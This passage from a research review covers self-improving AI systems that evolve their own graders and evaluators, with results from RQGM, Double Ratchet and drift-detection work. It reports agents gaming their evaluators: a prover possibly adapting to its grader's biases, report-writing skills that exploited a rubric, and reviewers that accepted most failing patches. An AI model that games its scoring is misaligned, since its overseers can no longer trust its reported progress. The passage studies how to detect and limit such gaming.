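The evidence is better for graders of mathematical proofs, because their grades can be compared with human ones, whereas the writers' results depend on another AI judge. RQGM's evolved grader reached 9% higher accuracy than earlier self-improving systems, a difference of at most nine items on the 100-item test.

The first of two changes to the grader made it check a list of required steps and apply strict standards. The second made it more generous to short proofs and to solutions that differed from the reference. The graders also had a reference solution for every problem, so a persuasive style was less likely to mislead them.

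The results for proof-writing agents are mixed. Three graders scored each prover on 20 problems. The best RQGM prover averaged 4.33 out of 7, compared with 3.73 for the baseline and 4.07 for a human-designed pipeline. But RQGM's grader gave its prover full marks on 12 problems, while the other two gave it full marks on 8 and 9. All three gave the baseline full marks on 9 and the human-designed pipeline full marks on 11. RQGM's grader may have recognised correct proofs that the others missed, or the prover may have adapted to that grader's biases.

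On Polyglot, RQGM added a code reviewer to the usual tests. The baseline used 1.35 to 1.72 times as many tokens as RQGM. RQGM's final agent solved 119 of the 166 held-out tasks, and the baseline's solved 116.

In an experiment on DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, some reviewers were promoted for scoring higher on the anchor but gave the search almost no information. RQGM replaced the code reviewer 11 times, using eight different reviewers. The six that served between the original and the final reviewer accepted about 93% of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests, but also about 89% of those that failed.

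Only the final reviewer accepted passing patches at a clearly higher rate than failing ones (35% versus 21%). The difference was still small, and the reviewer rejected most of the working code. RQGM's best coding agent solved 82.1% of the held-out DeepSWE tasks, compared with 75.0% for the baseline, but the search had created that agent after only three replacements. Better reviewer verdicts are therefore unlikely to explain how the search found it. Changes to shared code or the normal test results are more plausible explanations.

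*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) explains that an anchor consists of fixed outputs, so a judge's score on it can't change when a new agent starts making a different kind of mistake. To find out whether a judge still works, someone has to label some of the new agent's outputs.

### Double Ratchet

*Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Double Ratchet, a system that also improves an agent and its evaluator together. The agent part creates, revises and removes skills, which are reusable instructions for certain kinds of task. The evaluator part builds a metric from small detectors that each look for one kind of fault. People can inspect these detectors, whereas the reasons behind a language model's overall verdict may be unclear.

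Double Ratchet searches for combinations of detectors that agree with a reference set of only ten items, which is little evidence. A metric that is right on 75% of outputs would match all ten items about 6% of the time, so about six out of 100 such metrics would look perfect by luck. Double Ratchet therefore also uses agreement over unlabelled outputs, and checks the metric against a second set of reference items not used in the search.

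The experiments covered programming, database queries and report writing. The first two have correct answers, so the study could compare skills evolved with the new metric against skills evolved with the true one. Reports have no reference answers, so the study used the best available rubric in place of the true metric. Across the three tasks, skills evolved with the new metric achieved 88% to 110% of the improvement on held-out tasks that the true metric or rubric produced. For example, if skills evolved with the true metric gained 20 points, those evolved with the new metric would gain 17.6 to 22 points.

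For programming and database queries, this is good evidence that the metric can stand in for correct answers. For reports, it only shows that the metric worked about as well as another imperfect score. The report-writing skills did learn to exploit the rubric. A separate judge revealed the problem, and adding one detector fixed it. Another judge then preferred the new reports to the originals in 77% of the pairs where it reached a decision, though that judge was also automated.

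Without the safeguards based on the anchor, the metric collapsed into a detector useless for telling good outputs from bad. RQGM and Double Ratchet therefore both depend on a small part of the evaluation that the agent can't change. RQGM uses it to choose between complete evaluators, while Double Ratchet uses it to build a metric out of simpler checks.

### A fixed evaluator or a changing one?

The main argument for a fixed evaluator is that every score means the same thing throughout the run. The guarantees against false acceptances over a long run depend on this. With a changing evaluator, a series of apparent improvements can lead to a worse agent, as in this invented case:

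| Agent | Old evaluator | New evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 55% |
| B | 60% | 40% |
| C | 45% | 50% |

B replaces A under the old evaluator, and C then replaces B under the new one, even if the system re-scores B first. Each decision is correct by the evaluator in use, but C is worse than A according to both. The system could detect this only by re-scoring A as well. RQGM can re-score A because it keeps A in its archive, but its guarantees cover only the search within each epoch.

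Keeping an evaluator fixed can also take work, because a company may update the model behind it. *Who Drifted* (2026) tests a way to detect this by mixing items with known scores into the evaluation. In a simulation on one dataset where the evaluator's scores fell by 0.25, the method detected the change in at least 97% of runs for every type of task, typically after about 100 to 130 items.

The case for changing the evaluator is that scores comparable across versions of the agent are of little use once they stop distinguishing good changes from bad ones. In a blog post about RQGM, Iacob and colleagues argue that a self-improving agent can only get as good as the test that scores it. Changing the evaluator can also close a loophole after someone finds it, whereas a fixed evaluator would keep rewarding the exploit.

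But RQGM doesn't remove the limit of a fixed test. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that the anchor confines an evaluator to what the anchor can measure, and that a biased anchor can produce biased evaluators. They hope to go further by adding other goals, such as the penalty for accepting AI-written papers. Each added goal needs its own justification, since the anchor can't show whether the goal is good.

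A system can use a changing evaluator to guide the search and a fixed one to check the results. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) also separates the two measures, although its search measure doesn't change. Every ten iterations, it compares the gain on the search measure with the gain on an audit that the modifier can't see. If the search gain is 12 points and the audit gain is 4, the 8-point gap is a warning that the search may be exploiting its measure. The system can then undo changes. Because this lets the audit influence the search, a third measure stays unused until the end.

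For coding agents, the final measure could be a set of new tasks with reliable tests. For paper writing, human reviewers would probably have to judge papers written by the first and final agents under the same conditions. This is expensive, but it is needed only once or a few times in a run, while the changing evaluator handles the thousands of comparisons in between.
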